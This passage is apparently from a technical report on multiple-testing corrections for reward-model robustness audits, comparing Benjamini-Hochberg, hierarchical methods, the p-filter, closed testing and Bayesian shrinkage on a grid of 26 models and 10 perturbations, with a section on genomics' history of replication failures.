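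These results make the Benjamini-Yekutieli version look too cautious for most audits. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) summarises earlier work on weak dependence, in which the false discovery proportion in large families behaves much as it does under independence. Dependence mainly affects how much that proportion varies, rather than its average, which is the FDR. For an auditor with correlated cells, an FDR of 6% is therefore less of a concern than the chance that their own list is mostly wrong.

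### Altered, faulty and added cells

Because the threshold rises with the number of findings, a few very small p-values make it easier for other cells to pass. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, studied an adversary who knows which effects are real and can change a few p-values before the method runs. Their simplest attack moves $c$ large p-values from cells without a real effect below the threshold. This adds $c$ false alarms and may cause other cells to pass. The attack raises the FDR by the expected value of $c/k$, where $k$ is the number of cells declared afterwards. Changing one p-value adds about 14 percentage points if seven cells are declared, and about one point if 102 are.

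A software fault can cause this without anyone attacking the audit. Suppose a fault gave the Gemma model p-values near zero for emphasis marks and synonyms. The four p-values between 0.016 and 0.025 would then take ranks three to six, and the largest would meet the sixth threshold of 0.030. The correction would flag six cells instead of none because two were faulty. An auditor should therefore investigate implausibly extreme results before applying the correction.

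The choice of perturbations has a similar effect. Adding three perturbations that are certain to hurt the Gemma model would expand the family to 13 tests and make the seventh threshold 0.027. The same four cells would then pass, although nothing about them has changed. A developer could also reduce the Llama model's original six findings to four by adding 20 harmless perturbations to its family. Fixing the list of perturbations before scoring any prompts prevents both problems.

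### Estimating how many cells are robust

The FDR limit of $\alpha m_0/m$ leaves room for improvement if the auditor can estimate the share of cells without a real effect. John Storey proposed an estimate based on the large p-values. Strong real effects rarely produce a p-value above, say, $\tau = 0.5$, while half the cells with no effect do. The estimated share is therefore

$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{\text{number of p-values above } \tau}{m(1-\tau)},$$

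with a maximum of one. The auditor then runs Benjamini-Hochberg at $\alpha/\hat\pi_0$ instead of $\alpha$.

In the full chat grid, 66 of the 260 derived p-values are above 0.5, so the estimated share of true nulls is 66/130, or 51%. This raises the nominal level from 5% to 9.8% and the number of declared cells from 101 to about 114.

The estimate also shows which entries on the original list are doubtful. If about 132 cells have no real effect, then by chance about 0.7 of them should have a p-value below 0.005, and about 1.9 should have one between 0.005 and the final threshold of 0.019. The list has 84 cells in the first range and 17 in the second, so fewer than 1% of the findings in the first range are likely to be false alarms, compared with about 11% in the second.

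Storey's estimate is unreliable when cells are strongly dependent. Li and Barber (2016), in *Multiple testing with the structure adaptive Benjamini-Hochberg algorithm*, point out that using it can lose control of the FDR even under positive dependence, where the original method keeps control. For example, all ten of the Gemma model's p-values are below 0.5, so the estimated share of robust cells is zero and the corrected level would be infinite. Ten real weaknesses could produce this pattern, but so could an unlucky set of prompts that all ten cells share.

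Another way to gain power is to weight the tests. In the weighted version by Christopher Genovese and colleagues, the auditor divides each p-value by a weight before running Benjamini-Hochberg, and the weights average one. Suppose earlier audits suggested that changes to responses do more harm than changes to prompts, so the auditor gave response changes a weight of 1.5 and prompt changes a weight of 0.5. The procedure would then declare three weaknesses in the Gemma model: lengthening and the two kinds of translation. But the weights must not depend on the p-values they modify, so an auditor who chose them after reading the table above would lose the guarantee.

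### The group-aware version in Reward Auditor

Li and Barber relaxed this restriction by letting the weights depend on the data in a limited way. Their version for groups, which matches an earlier proposal by Hu and colleagues, gives every cell in a group the same estimated probability of having no real effect. Groups with many apparent weaknesses then get a more lenient threshold. Zang and colleagues adapted this method for their audit, where the natural groups are the five prompt perturbations and the five response perturbations.

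In their definition, each of the $L$ tests has a weight $\hat w_i$ between zero and one, the estimated probability that its null hypothesis is true. The method finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ p-values satisfy

$$\hat p_i \le \frac{\alpha k}{L\,\hat w_i},$$

and declares the cells that meet this threshold at that $k$. With all weights equal to one, this is plain Benjamini-Hochberg. With smaller weights, the threshold can rise as high as $\alpha/\hat w_i$, which is above 0.05.

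The definition does not specify how to estimate the weights. Storey's estimate within each group is the obvious choice and is close to what Li and Barber recommend. For the Llama model, one of the five p-values in each group is above 0.5, so both groups get a weight of 1/2.5, or 0.4. The largest possible $k$ is eight, so the threshold is 0.05 × 8/(10 × 0.4), or 0.10. All eight cells with a p-value below 0.05 pass, and so would a cell with a p-value of 0.09.

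A threshold of 0.10 would be acceptable if only four of the ten cells had no real effect, because it would produce 0.4 false alarms on average, or 5% of a list of eight. But five p-values are far too few to estimate the share of cells with no real effect. In a group of five independent cells without any real effect, the estimate is 0.4 or lower 19% of the time, though the true share is 1.

The Gemma model makes the problem plain. Both of its groups have an estimate of zero, so the auditor must set a minimum weight, and the choice decides the result:

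| Minimum weight | Threshold reached | Cells declared vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain Benjamini-Hochberg) | None | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 10 |

With a minimum of 0.1, even the synonym cell counts as a weakness, at a p-value of 0.38.

Li and Barber also cap the threshold at $\tau$, and they apply the cap while searching for $k$. Zang and colleagues make the cap optional and apply it after the search, which can produce findings that Li and Barber's method would not declare. Suppose all ten weights are 0.1, one p-value is 0.09, the other nine are 0.4, and the cap is 0.10. Without the cap, all ten p-values meet the threshold of 0.5, so $k$ is ten. The cap then removes the nine cells at 0.4 but keeps the cell at 0.09, which met its threshold only because the other nine counted toward $k$. If the cap applies during the search, the method declares nothing.

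### A guarantee that is empty at ten tests

Zang and colleagues support their version with an FDR bound that they adapted from Li and Barber's theorem for dependent tests. In Li and Barber's form, with $\eta$ for the cap, it is

$$\alpha\left[1 + \sqrt{r\sqrt{\log(eL^2)}}\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{\epsilon}(1-\eta)} + \frac{4\kappa^{1/4}}{\sqrt{\alpha c}}\right) + \sqrt{\frac{\log L}{L}}\,\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\alpha c\sqrt2}\right] + P(\hat k < cL).$$

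Here $r$ measures how freely the weights can adapt to the data, $\epsilon$ is the smallest weight allowed, and $\kappa$ is one for independent tests and larger for correlated ones. The last term is the probability of declaring fewer than a fixed fraction $c$ of the tests significant.

The most favourable values are $\epsilon = 1$, $\kappa = 1$, $c = 1$ and a cap close to zero. The measure $r$ cannot be smaller than 0.246 for ten tests, even if all the weights are fixed at one. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the parts of the bound are then:

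| Part of the bound | Value at ten tests |
|---|---|
| The nominal level $\alpha$ | 0.05 |
| Term with $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ | 0.15 |
| Term with $\kappa^{1/4}$ | 0.68 |
| Term with $\log L / L$ | 0.34 |
| Sum | 1.22 |

One term of the bound is already 68%, and the full sum is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing about the FDR. The sum is even larger when tests are correlated or there are fewer findings. For all 260 chat cells, it is about 61% in the best case and about 100% if the auditor declares findings in 101 of them. The theorem is meant for much larger families of tests.

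The adapted proof also has an error in the false discovery proportion. Li and Barber count only declared cells without a real effect, but Zang and colleagues sum over all the tests, so their expression equals one whenever the auditor declares anything, even if every declared weakness is real. The proof therefore does not establish the claim for Reward Auditor, though Li and Barber's own theorem is unaffected.

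Li and Barber give a tighter bound for independent tests. With a minimum weight of 0.4 and $\tau = 0.5$, it limits the FDR to 10.6% for two groups of five tests and to 6.1% for two groups of 130. An auditor with hundreds of nearly independent cells could therefore use group weights with little risk. For ten correlated cells, plain Benjamini-Hochberg has the better guarantee.

### Which correction the published stars contain

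Plain Benjamini-Hochberg within each model accounts for the stars of every model except Qwen3-8B. This suggests that Zang and colleagues did not use the group weights for their chat table. The group-aware version with Storey's estimate would have added two stars to the Llama model's six. The table shows no stars for the Gemma model, but the group-aware version would have given it at least four if the minimum weight was 0.4 or lower, and some with any common weight below about 0.8.

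This recomputation uses rounded effect sizes, so it can show what the table is consistent with, but not what the software did. It also suggests that the correction determines only whether a cell gets a star, while the uncorrected p-value determines how many. The Llama model's cell for typing errors has two stars, which stand for p < 0.01, but its derived p-value is 0.0054 before correction and 0.0135 after. Two stars therefore may not indicate significance at the 0.01 level after correction.

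Qwen3-8B has stars for effect sizes of 0.206, 0.166, 0.151, 0.141 and 0.109. The last two correspond to p-values of about 0.056 and 0.11, which are not significant even without a correction. There are several possible explanations:

- **Group weights.** Storey's estimate gives weights of 0.8 for the prompt group and 0.4 for the response group. The method then declares only one cell, lengthening.
- **More comparisons for this model.** An effect of 0.109 becomes significant with about 230 comparisons instead of 129. But the effect of 0.166 would then have earned two stars, and the table gives it one.
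- **A few dominant prompts.** If one or two prompts accounted for most of the variation, the exact sign-flip test could differ greatly from the approximation. Checking this requires the differences for each prompt.
- **A copying error.** On the chat prompts of RewardBench, Zang and colleagues report the same effect sizes for this model as on RM-Bench for four perturbations: −0.081, 0.034, 0.019 and −0.302. Two different sets of prompts would hardly agree to three decimals four times.

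The copying error is the most likely of these. Other rows for general chat models look irregular too. In the RewardBench table, for example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has two stars for an effect size of 0.024, a result that would require more than 9,000 prompts. The results for these models need checking against the original data before anyone relies on them.

### One family of 260 cells or 26 families of ten

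Treating the chat grid as one family gives 101 findings, compared with 102 when each model is treated separately. But the results change for eight models, listed in the table.

| Reward model | Declared in its own family of 10 | Declared in the family of 260 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2 | 3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 6 | 5 |
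| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 5 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg | 6 | 5 |
| Llama3-8B-IDRM | 7 | 6 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft | 7 | 6 |
| The other 18 models | 68 | 68 |
| Total | 102 | 101 |

The single family has one threshold for every cell, 101 × 0.05/260, or 0.019. In separate families, the threshold depends on each model's own results. A model with seven findings has a threshold of 0.035, while a model with none would have needed a p-value of 0.005 or lower for its first finding. Pooling therefore makes the test stricter for models with many weaknesses and more lenient for models with few.

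The Gemma model's p-values for lengthening and for translation with restructuring are both 0.016, which is too high to count as findings within the model's own family of tests but low enough in the pool of all models. The evidence about this model is the same in both analyses, but the other 25 models add 99 findings to the pool, and the method accepts a few more false alarms when they will be a small share of a long list.

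That reasoning is sound for someone who reads the whole list, but not for the developer of one robust model. If a model has no real weakness and its ten results are independent, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.019 is about 18%. If those ten results were treated as their own family, the chance of any false alarm would be at most 5%.

Treating each model as a separate family has the opposite defect. Suppose 25 models are robust and another has four real weaknesses, all of which the audit finds. Each robust model has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the combined list contains more than one false alarm on average, next to the four true findings. Roughly a quarter of the list is false alarms, even though each model's own FDR is at most 5%.

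The repeated audit on RewardBench gives a rough check on the cells that changed. The Gemma model's two extra findings did not recur. Their effect sizes were −0.024 for lengthening and −0.123 for translation with restructuring, so confidence rose slightly in both. The extra finding for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a web link, recurred with an effect size of 0.116. Of the five findings that pooling removed, all except the Llama model's weakness to usernames recurred, with effect sizes between 0.38 and 0.72. This is evidence for separate families, but it is weaker than it seems, because the four that recurred are all response perturbations, which lowered the confidence of most models on RewardBench.

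The choice should still depend on the claim the auditor wants to make, as it does for the FWER. An auditor who wants to name the vulnerable models and list their weaknesses needs error control at both levels, which neither version provides.

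## Testing in levels: models, groups of perturbations, single perturbations

Hierarchical testing limits errors both among the models an audit flags and among the weaknesses it lists for them. The auditor first tests each model as a whole, then tests single perturbations only in the models that failed. The main methods differ in how they set the threshold for the single-perturbation tests and which error rate they limit.

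### Why 26 corrections at 5% do not give 5% over the flagged models

Separate Benjamini-Hochberg corrections at 5% also limit the average false discovery proportion over all 26 models to 5%. But models without findings count as zero in that average, and readers look only at the models with findings.

Suppose 20 of the 26 models are robust, and the audit always finds the weaknesses of the other six without any false alarms. Each robust model still has a 5% chance of at least one finding, so on average the audit flags one robust model along with the six weak ones. All of that model's findings are false. The average proportion of false findings per model is then under 4% over all 26 models but about 13% over the flagged ones.

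The problem grows as the selection becomes stricter. Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, calculated how often false alarms occur when a researcher keeps only the families with a p-value below 0.05, then applies Bonferroni at 5% within each. With 100 families and no real effects, the average share of selected families containing a false alarm is 12% when each family has ten tests and 51% when each has two.

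No method can guarantee a 5% error rate for each flagged model separately. If the audit flags every model with at least one finding, any robust model it flags is certain to have a false alarm. Benjamini and Bogomolov therefore aim to limit the average error over the selected families of tests.

### Testing a model as a whole

The first level needs one p-value per model, for the null hypothesis that no perturbation lowers its confidence. The Simes test sorts the model's $k$ p-values and computes

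$$p_{\text{Simes}} = \min_{j}\; \frac{k}{j}\, p_{(j)},$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th smallest. For Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, the minimum comes from the fourth p-value, 0.025 × 10/4, or 0.063. The Simes p-value is also the lowest level at which Benjamini-Hochberg would declare anything in the model, as Barber and Ramdas (2015), in *The p-filter*, point out. The test is exact for independent p-values and conservative for positively dependent ones.

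Fisher's test adds up the evidence from all the cells. Its statistic is $-2\sum \ln p_j$, which has a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom if the $k$ cells are independent and have no real effects. For the same Gemma model, the statistic is 52.9 with 20 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.00008.

The two results differ so much partly because Fisher's test is good at detecting many small effects, and this model has ten small falls. But the test also treats the ten cells as independent, even though they share prompts. If every pair of t-statistics had a correlation of 0.5, a version of Fisher's test that allows for this would give a p-value of about 0.03. An auditor should use the plain version only when the cells use separate prompts.

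Simes is better than Fisher's test at detecting a single large effect. With one p-value of 0.001 and nine of 0.5, Simes gives a combined p-value of 0.01 and Fisher's test gives 0.16.

### Testing the selected models at a reduced level

Benjamini and Bogomolov's rule has three steps:

1. Select the promising models, for example by applying Benjamini-Hochberg to their Simes p-values.
2. Count the selected models, $R$ out of $m$.
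3. Within each selected model, apply the usual correction at level $q \times R/m$ instead of $q$.

The proof is short if the models are independent. For any one model, let $k$ be the total number of models selected if that one is, given the other models' results. The correction within that model runs at level $kq/m$, so the model's expected error is at most $kq/m$. The model makes up $1/k$ of the average over selected models, so it contributes at most $q/m$, and all $m$ models together contribute at most $q$.

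The argument requires a selection rule under which changing a selected model's p-values does not change the number of models selected, as long as that model stays selected. Benjamini-Hochberg and Holm's method have this property, but versions that estimate the share of robust cells do not. Benjamini and Bogomolov also prove the result for positively dependent p-values when Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg is used within each model.

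In the chat results of Zang and colleagues, 21 of the 26 models have a Simes p-value below 0.05. The largest of these 21 p-values is 0.013, and the smallest among the other models is Gemma's 0.063, so Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% selects exactly these 21 models. The auditor then tests the perturbations of each selected model at 0.05 × 21/26, or 0.0404.

For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, this lowers the sixth threshold from 0.030 to 0.024. The p-value for usernames is 0.028, so the model has five findings instead of six. Three other models lose one finding each, and the total falls from 102 to 98.

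The reduction is small because most of the models failed. If only one of the 26 had failed, its level would be 0.05/26. If that model had only one weakness, detecting it would require a p-value of at most 0.00019, the Bonferroni threshold for the whole grid.

The auditor can control a different error rate at the second level. With Holm's method at 0.0404, the Llama model has the same four findings as before, and the expected share of flagged models with any false alarm is at most 5%. The proof of this bound requires independence between models, but the models here share their prompts.

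The false discovery proportion averaged over models can differ from the proportion in the combined list. Benjamini and Bogomolov give an example with 40 selected families. Thirty-six have one correct finding each, and the other four have ten findings each, five of them wrong. The average false discovery proportion is 5%, but 20 of the 76 findings, or 26%, are wrong. The average can also be higher than the proportion in the combined list. If 20 families have one correct and one wrong finding each, and another 20 have 18 correct findings each, the average is 25%, but only 5% of the combined list is wrong.

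### Trees with more than two levels

The ten perturbations also form two groups, five that change the prompt and five that change the responses. An auditor may want to say that a model is vulnerable to prompt changes before saying which ones. This grouping gives a tree with models at the top, groups below them and single perturbations at the bottom.

Daniel Yekutieli proposed an early method for such trees. The auditor runs Benjamini-Hochberg on the top level, then runs it separately on the children of each rejected hypothesis at the same level $q$, and continues down the tree until nothing more is rejected. With only two levels, models and perturbations, this method returns the same 102 cells as separate corrections.

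Yekutieli distinguished three error rates, one for all findings in the tree, one for findings at a single level, and one for only the most specific findings on each branch. According to *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2017), the guarantees depend on very strong independence assumptions. Cells that share prompts do not meet these assumptions.

Bogomolov and colleagues extended the rule for selected families to any number of levels. Their method, TreeBH, works as follows on the audit:

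1. Compute a Simes p-value for each group from its five cells, and one for each model from its two groups.
2. Apply Benjamini-Hochberg at level $q$ to the models.
3. In each selected model, apply it to the two groups at $q$ times the share of models selected.
4. In each selected group, apply it to the five cells at that level times the share of the model's groups selected.

With Simes p-values and the same $q$ throughout, every selected model and group has at least one finding below it. The method limits a weighted average of the false discovery proportion at each level. At the lowest level, the auditor averages the proportions across each model's selected groups, then averages those averages across the selected models. A false alarm therefore adds less to the weighted average when it is on a branch with many findings.

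The chat grid again has 21 selected models. For 14 of them, both groups pass, and the auditor tests their cells at level 0.0404. For the other seven, only the response group passes, so the auditor tests its cells at half that level, 0.0202.

TreeBH flags 99 cells, one more than the two-level rule. The extra cell is lengthening in Llama3-8B-IDRM, with a p-value of 0.034. The two-level rule ranks it seventh of ten cells, where the threshold is 0.028. TreeBH ranks it last of five response perturbations, where the threshold rises to 0.0404 because the other four are also significant. The model's weakness to lengthening recurred on RewardBench prompts, with an effect size of 0.40.

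The guarantee holds at every level if there is positive dependence among all the cells and the auditor uses Simes p-values and the same $q$ throughout. Bogomolov and colleagues also give a version for arbitrary dependence, which lowers the significance levels much as the Benjamini-Yekutieli method does. Based on their simulations, they think this adjustment is unnecessary for many kinds of dependence that occur in practice.

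Using a tree changes which findings survive as well as how many. The TreeBH paper tested 496 types of gut bacteria for a link with colorectal cancer, using an eight-level tree based on biological classification. Plain Benjamini-Hochberg selected 33 types, while TreeBH selected 19, including four species that the plain method missed. Two of those four belong to the group of bacteria that the original study focused on. Nobody knows which of these associations are real, so the comparison shows only that the tree favours findings with related findings nearby in the tree.

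### Models crossed with perturbations

A tree puts either models or perturbations at the top, but an audit often makes claims about both, such as "these models are vulnerable" and "translation is harmful". The p-filter by Barber and Ramdas handles crossed groupings like these, by model and by perturbation.

Correcting separately at each level can give contradictory results. In the chat grid, Benjamini-Hochberg over all 260 cells finds weaknesses in the Gemma model and in Qwen3-8B, while the test of whole models finds none in either. Deleting the three contradictory cells leaves 98 findings, but the 5% guarantee no longer holds. The threshold of 0.0194 was set for 101 findings and allows up to 260 × 0.0194, or 5.05, expected false alarms, which is 5.15% of 98.

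The p-filter adjusts the thresholds together:

1. Compute a Simes p-value for each model over its ten cells and for each perturbation over its 26 cells.
2. Set three thresholds, for cells, models and perturbations, each starting at 0.05.
3. Keep a cell only if its own p-value, its model's and its perturbation's are all at or below their thresholds.
4. For each of the three layers, multiply the threshold by the number of items in the layer and divide by the number that still have a finding. If the result exceeds 5%, lower the threshold.
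5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all three estimates are at most 5%.

For the chat grid, the final thresholds are 0.0188 for cells, 0.0404 for models and 0.05 for perturbations. All ten perturbations pass, though extra spaces passes only narrowly, with a Simes p-value of 0.045. The p-filter selects 98 cells, the same number as the two-level rule, but the sets differ slightly. The p-filter includes the web link for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and leaves out translation with restructuring for GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg.

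| Method | Models named | Cells named | What has an expected value of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg within each model | 21 | 102 | False share of findings, averaged over all 26 models |
| Benjamini-Hochberg over all cells | 23 | 101 | False share of the combined list |
| Benjamini and Bogomolov's rule | 21 | 98 | False share of the named models, and of findings averaged over those models |
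| TreeBH with two groups per model | 21 | 99 | The same, plus the false share of groups averaged over the named models |
| p-filter | 21 | 98 | False shares of cells, of models and of perturbations |

These guarantees assume positive dependence. The p-filter does not limit the average share of false alarms within the selected models, so it is more useful to someone reading the whole grid than to the developer of one model. *A unified treatment of multiple testing with prior knowledge using the p-filter* (2017) extends the method to let the auditor use prior knowledge.

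The choice of method matters little for this grid because so many models have clear weaknesses. The hierarchical methods flag the same 21 models. Their main advantage over the pooled correction is that they do not flag the Gemma model and Qwen3-8B, which the pooled correction flags because of the other models' results.

### How a badly drawn tree hides a severe failure

A hierarchical method never tests a perturbation if its group has been judged harmless. A severe failure can therefore go unreported because of the other perturbations in its group.

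Suppose an audit has 100 perturbations per model, in five groups of two and one group of 90 paraphrases. One perturbation has a p-value of 0.001 and the others show no evidence of failure. If that perturbation is in a group of two, the Simes p-value is 0.002 for the group and 0.012 for the model, so the model will probably be selected. If it is one of the 90 paraphrases, the group's p-value is 0.09 and the model's is at least 0.5. The auditor would then stop at the model level, even though the evidence for the failure is the same. Without any groups, the model's p-value would be 0.1.

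The choice of group test can have a similar effect. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has clear weaknesses to added headings and lists (effect size 0.31) and to translation (0.23). But synonyms raised its confidence by almost as much as translation lowered it, and its average effect over the ten perturbations is only 0.03. A test of that average would not flag the model, while the Simes test gives a p-value of 0.003.

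Groups work best when their members tend to fail together. An auditor should define the groups before seeing the results, keep rare but dangerous scenarios out of large groups of mild ones, and give any scenario that could block a release its own test outside the tree. The report should also list the largest effect in each unselected group, so that readers can see which scenarios were not tested individually.

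### Choosing cells after seeing the results

Each method so far produces one list, and its guarantee does not extend to a subset the reader picks from it. Closed testing, which Ruth Marcus and colleagues introduced in 1976, can provide a guarantee for every possible selection.

The auditor tests every set of cells against the null hypothesis that no cell in the set has a real effect. Ten cells form 1,023 such sets. The auditor declares a cell vulnerable only if every set that contains it is significant at the 0.05 level. A false alarm therefore requires the set of all cells without a real effect to be significant, because that set contains every cell that could be a false alarm. That set is significant at most 5% of the time, so the method controls the FWER. With a Bonferroni test for each set, the procedure reduces to Holm's method.

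In 2011, Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari showed that the same tests also limit the number of false alarms in any selection of cells. Call a set "possibly harmless" if it, or a larger set containing it, is not significant. The number of false alarms in a selection is at most the size of the largest possibly harmless set within it. Subtracting that size from the total number of cells selected gives the minimum number of real effects. These bounds hold with 95% confidence for all selections at once, so the auditor can choose cells after seeing the results.

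For the Llama model, with a Simes test for each set, the largest possibly harmless set has six cells: web link, username, extra spaces, translation with restructuring, lengthening and emphasis marks. Its p-value is 0.064. Adding typing errors would lower it to 0.038. At least four of the ten cells therefore have real effects. Other selections give these bounds:

| Selection from the Llama model's results | Cells | Real effects, at least |
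|---|---|---|
| All perturbations | 10 | 4 |
| Response perturbations | 5 | 3 |
| Prompt perturbations | 5 | 1 |
| Web link and username | 2 | 0 |

The web link and the username were both significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but a developer who reads only those two entries has no assurance that either effect is real.

With all 260 chat cells as the test family, the auditor can conclude that at least about 68 of the 101 cells found by Benjamini-Hochberg are real effects. This bound is lower than a 5% FDR might suggest because it has to hold in 95% of audits, while the FDR is an average over repeated audits. The auditor can also single out translation after seeing the results and conclude that it harms at least 17 of the 26 models. Brain-imaging researchers use such bounds for regions they choose after seeing a scan. The Simes version again relies on positive dependence.

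Closed testing long covered the FWER and bounds of this kind but not the FDR, until *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) extended it using e-values. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. If the null is true, an e-value reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, so an auditor can reject at 20 or above. Unlike p-values, e-values can be averaged to give another e-value.

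The new principle assigns a value $e_S$ to every set $S$ of cells. The auditor may report a list $R$ if

$$e_S \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{|R\cap S|}{|R|}\quad\text{for every set } S.$$

One of these sets, $N$, consists of all the cells without a real effect. The auditor does not know which set it is, but the condition holds for every set, including $N$. For $S = N$, the fraction on the right is the false discovery proportion of the list, so this proportion is at most $\alpha e_N$. The expected value of $e_N$ is at most one, so the FDR is at most $\alpha$. Several lists may meet the condition, and the auditor can choose among them after seeing the data.

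*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) shows that the principle also covers classical closed testing and Goeman and Solari's bounds. *Bringing closure to FDR control* uses the principle to improve the Benjamini-Yekutieli method, and in its most general form the principle also lets the auditor choose the level $\alpha$ afterwards, in a specific sense. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) does the same for Benjamini-Hochberg, with a closed version that finds everything the original finds and sometimes more.

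An auditor can't test every set individually, because 260 cells form about 10^78 sets. For the Simes version, there are shortcuts that give the same answer without testing each set, so the auditor can calculate the bounds for the chat grid.

### Pulling noisy cells towards a group average

A hierarchical Bayesian model, the kind of multilevel model that Gelman and colleagues recommend in place of corrections, uses the same grouping to improve the estimates instead of setting thresholds. For model $j$ and perturbation $k$, let $\hat e_{jk}$ be the observed effect size and $\theta_{jk}$ the true one. A simple version is

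$$\hat e_{jk} \sim N(\theta_{jk}, s^2), \qquad \theta_{jk} \sim N(\mu_k, \tau_k^2).$$

The first part describes the random error from using a limited number of prompts. With 129 prompts, $s$ is about 0.088. The second part treats the true effects of one perturbation on different models as draws from a distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\tau_k$. The best estimate of the true effect is then

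$$\mu_k + w_k(\hat e_{jk} - \mu_k), \qquad w_k = \frac{\tau_k^2}{\tau_k^2 + s^2}.$$

A full Bayesian analysis would also allow for uncertainty about $\mu_k$ and $\tau_k$. The table uses simple estimates of both from the 26 models.

| | Gemma model, translation | Llama model, extra spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Observed effect size | 0.182 | 0.147 |
| Average over 26 models, $\mu_k$ | 0.385 | 0.031 |
| Spread of true effects, $\tau_k$ | 0.19 | 0.07 |
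| Weight on the observed value, $w_k$ | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| New estimate | 0.218 | 0.075 |
| 95% interval | 0.06 to 0.37 | −0.03 to 0.18 |

The two observed effects are similar, but the conclusions differ. Extra spaces do little to most models, so the Llama model's fall is probably partly due to chance, and its estimate is halved. Translation harms most models, so the Gemma model's estimate goes up, and its interval excludes zero by a wider margin than before. Neither cell was significant under Benjamini-Hochberg applied within each model.

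The result for translation depends on the assumption that the Gemma model resembles the others. The only other Gemma-based model in the audit had an effect size of 0.10, so a group of Gemma-based models would have lowered the estimate. On RewardBench prompts, translation slightly raised this model's confidence (−0.02), which suggests that the upward adjustment was a mistake, at least for chat prompts in general.

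Grouping the cells by reward model instead causes a different problem for the Gemma model. Its ten effect sizes vary less than they would from independent random error alone, so the estimated spread of the true effects is zero. Every perturbation then gets the same estimate, 0.12, including synonyms, whose observed effect was only 0.03. The effect sizes probably vary so little because the cells share prompts and unperturbed scores, which makes their errors correlated. A better statistical model would include a term for each prompt.

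Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tested models with such terms in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). They distinguish a language model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. An auditor who wants to make claims about chat prompts in general, not only the 129 in RM-Bench, needs the generalized accuracy.

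They ran simulations and evaluated 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, using generalized linear mixed models. These are regressions that treat some coefficients, such as the difficulty of each question, as draws from a distribution. The method estimated generalized accuracy correctly and measured its uncertainty more efficiently than existing approaches that don't use regression. It also estimated each question's difficulty and how much of the variation in results came from different sources.

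Keller and colleagues studied the accuracy of estimates, not false alarms across a grid of tests. If the assumed distributions are right, 95% of a Bayesian model's intervals contain the true effect on average, even for cells the auditor picks because they look bad. If the distributions are wrong, as they may be for the Gemma model, nothing limits the share of false alarms. An auditor can still use a hierarchical test to decide which weaknesses to name and a multilevel model to estimate their size.

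## How genomics dealt with thousands to millions of tests

Geneticists faced the problem of many tests long before reward model auditors did, and on a far larger scale. A scan of the human genome can involve millions of tests, and for years the field published findings that later failed to replicate. Much of what geneticists have changed since then also applies to audits, but some of it depends on conditions that a grid of reward models does not meet.

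### Candidate genes

Measuring DNA was expensive until the mid-2000s, so researchers tested only a few variants (positions where people's DNA differs) in genes they had biological reasons to suspect. By 2013 they had tested almost 200 of these candidate genes for a link with depression, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. Meta-analyses covered 26 of the genes and found seven significant at the 0.05 level, compared with about 1.3 expected by chance. The best-known claim, from 2003, was that stressful events lead to depression more often in people with a short version of a serotonin gene. Other papers have cited it more than 8,000 times.

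In gene-environment studies from 2000 to 2009, 96% of new findings were significant, but only 27% of attempts to replicate earlier findings were. The median study had 345 people. Later work showed that a study needs about 34,100 people to have 80% power to detect even the strongest common variant for depression at the 0.05 level. A study of 345 would detect it about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

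In 2019, psychiatric geneticists tested 18 candidate genes that had each featured in at least ten depression studies. They fixed their analysis in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. For 16 of the genes, they examined the most studied variant. They tested each variant against seven or eight measures of depression, and ran 32 further tests of whether circumstances such as childhood trauma changed its effect.

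The significance threshold was 0.05/16, or 0.0031, which corrects for the 16 variants but not for the many tests of each. With about 635 tests in total, about two p-values would fall below the threshold by chance alone. Only one did, for a variant that lowered a symptom score by 1.7% per copy. The serotonin variant's smallest p-value in 39 tests was 0.041. In tests of whole genes, one dopamine gene showed a clear association in the largest sample, but not in the other.

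Poor measurement is an unlikely explanation. In simulations, samples of this size almost always detected effects large enough for the small studies to have found, even when coin tosses replaced half of the diagnoses. More likely, most of the original findings were false alarms. Researchers could choose among outcomes, variants and subgroups, and they mostly submitted the combinations that worked to journals. Correcting for multiple tests within a paper cannot account for the tests that went unreported.

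### A threshold of five in 100 million

Cheaper measurement let geneticists test variants across the whole genome, in what they call a genome-wide association study. The usual 0.05 threshold is useless there. Suppose 100 of a million independent variants affect a disease. At 0.05 and 80% power, a study would find 80 of them along with about 50,000 false alarms. The field settled on a Bonferroni threshold instead:

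$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-8}.$$

At this level, the same study would produce an average of 0.05 false alarms. Even if power fell to 10%, it would still find ten real variants, and its list would almost certainly contain no false alarms.

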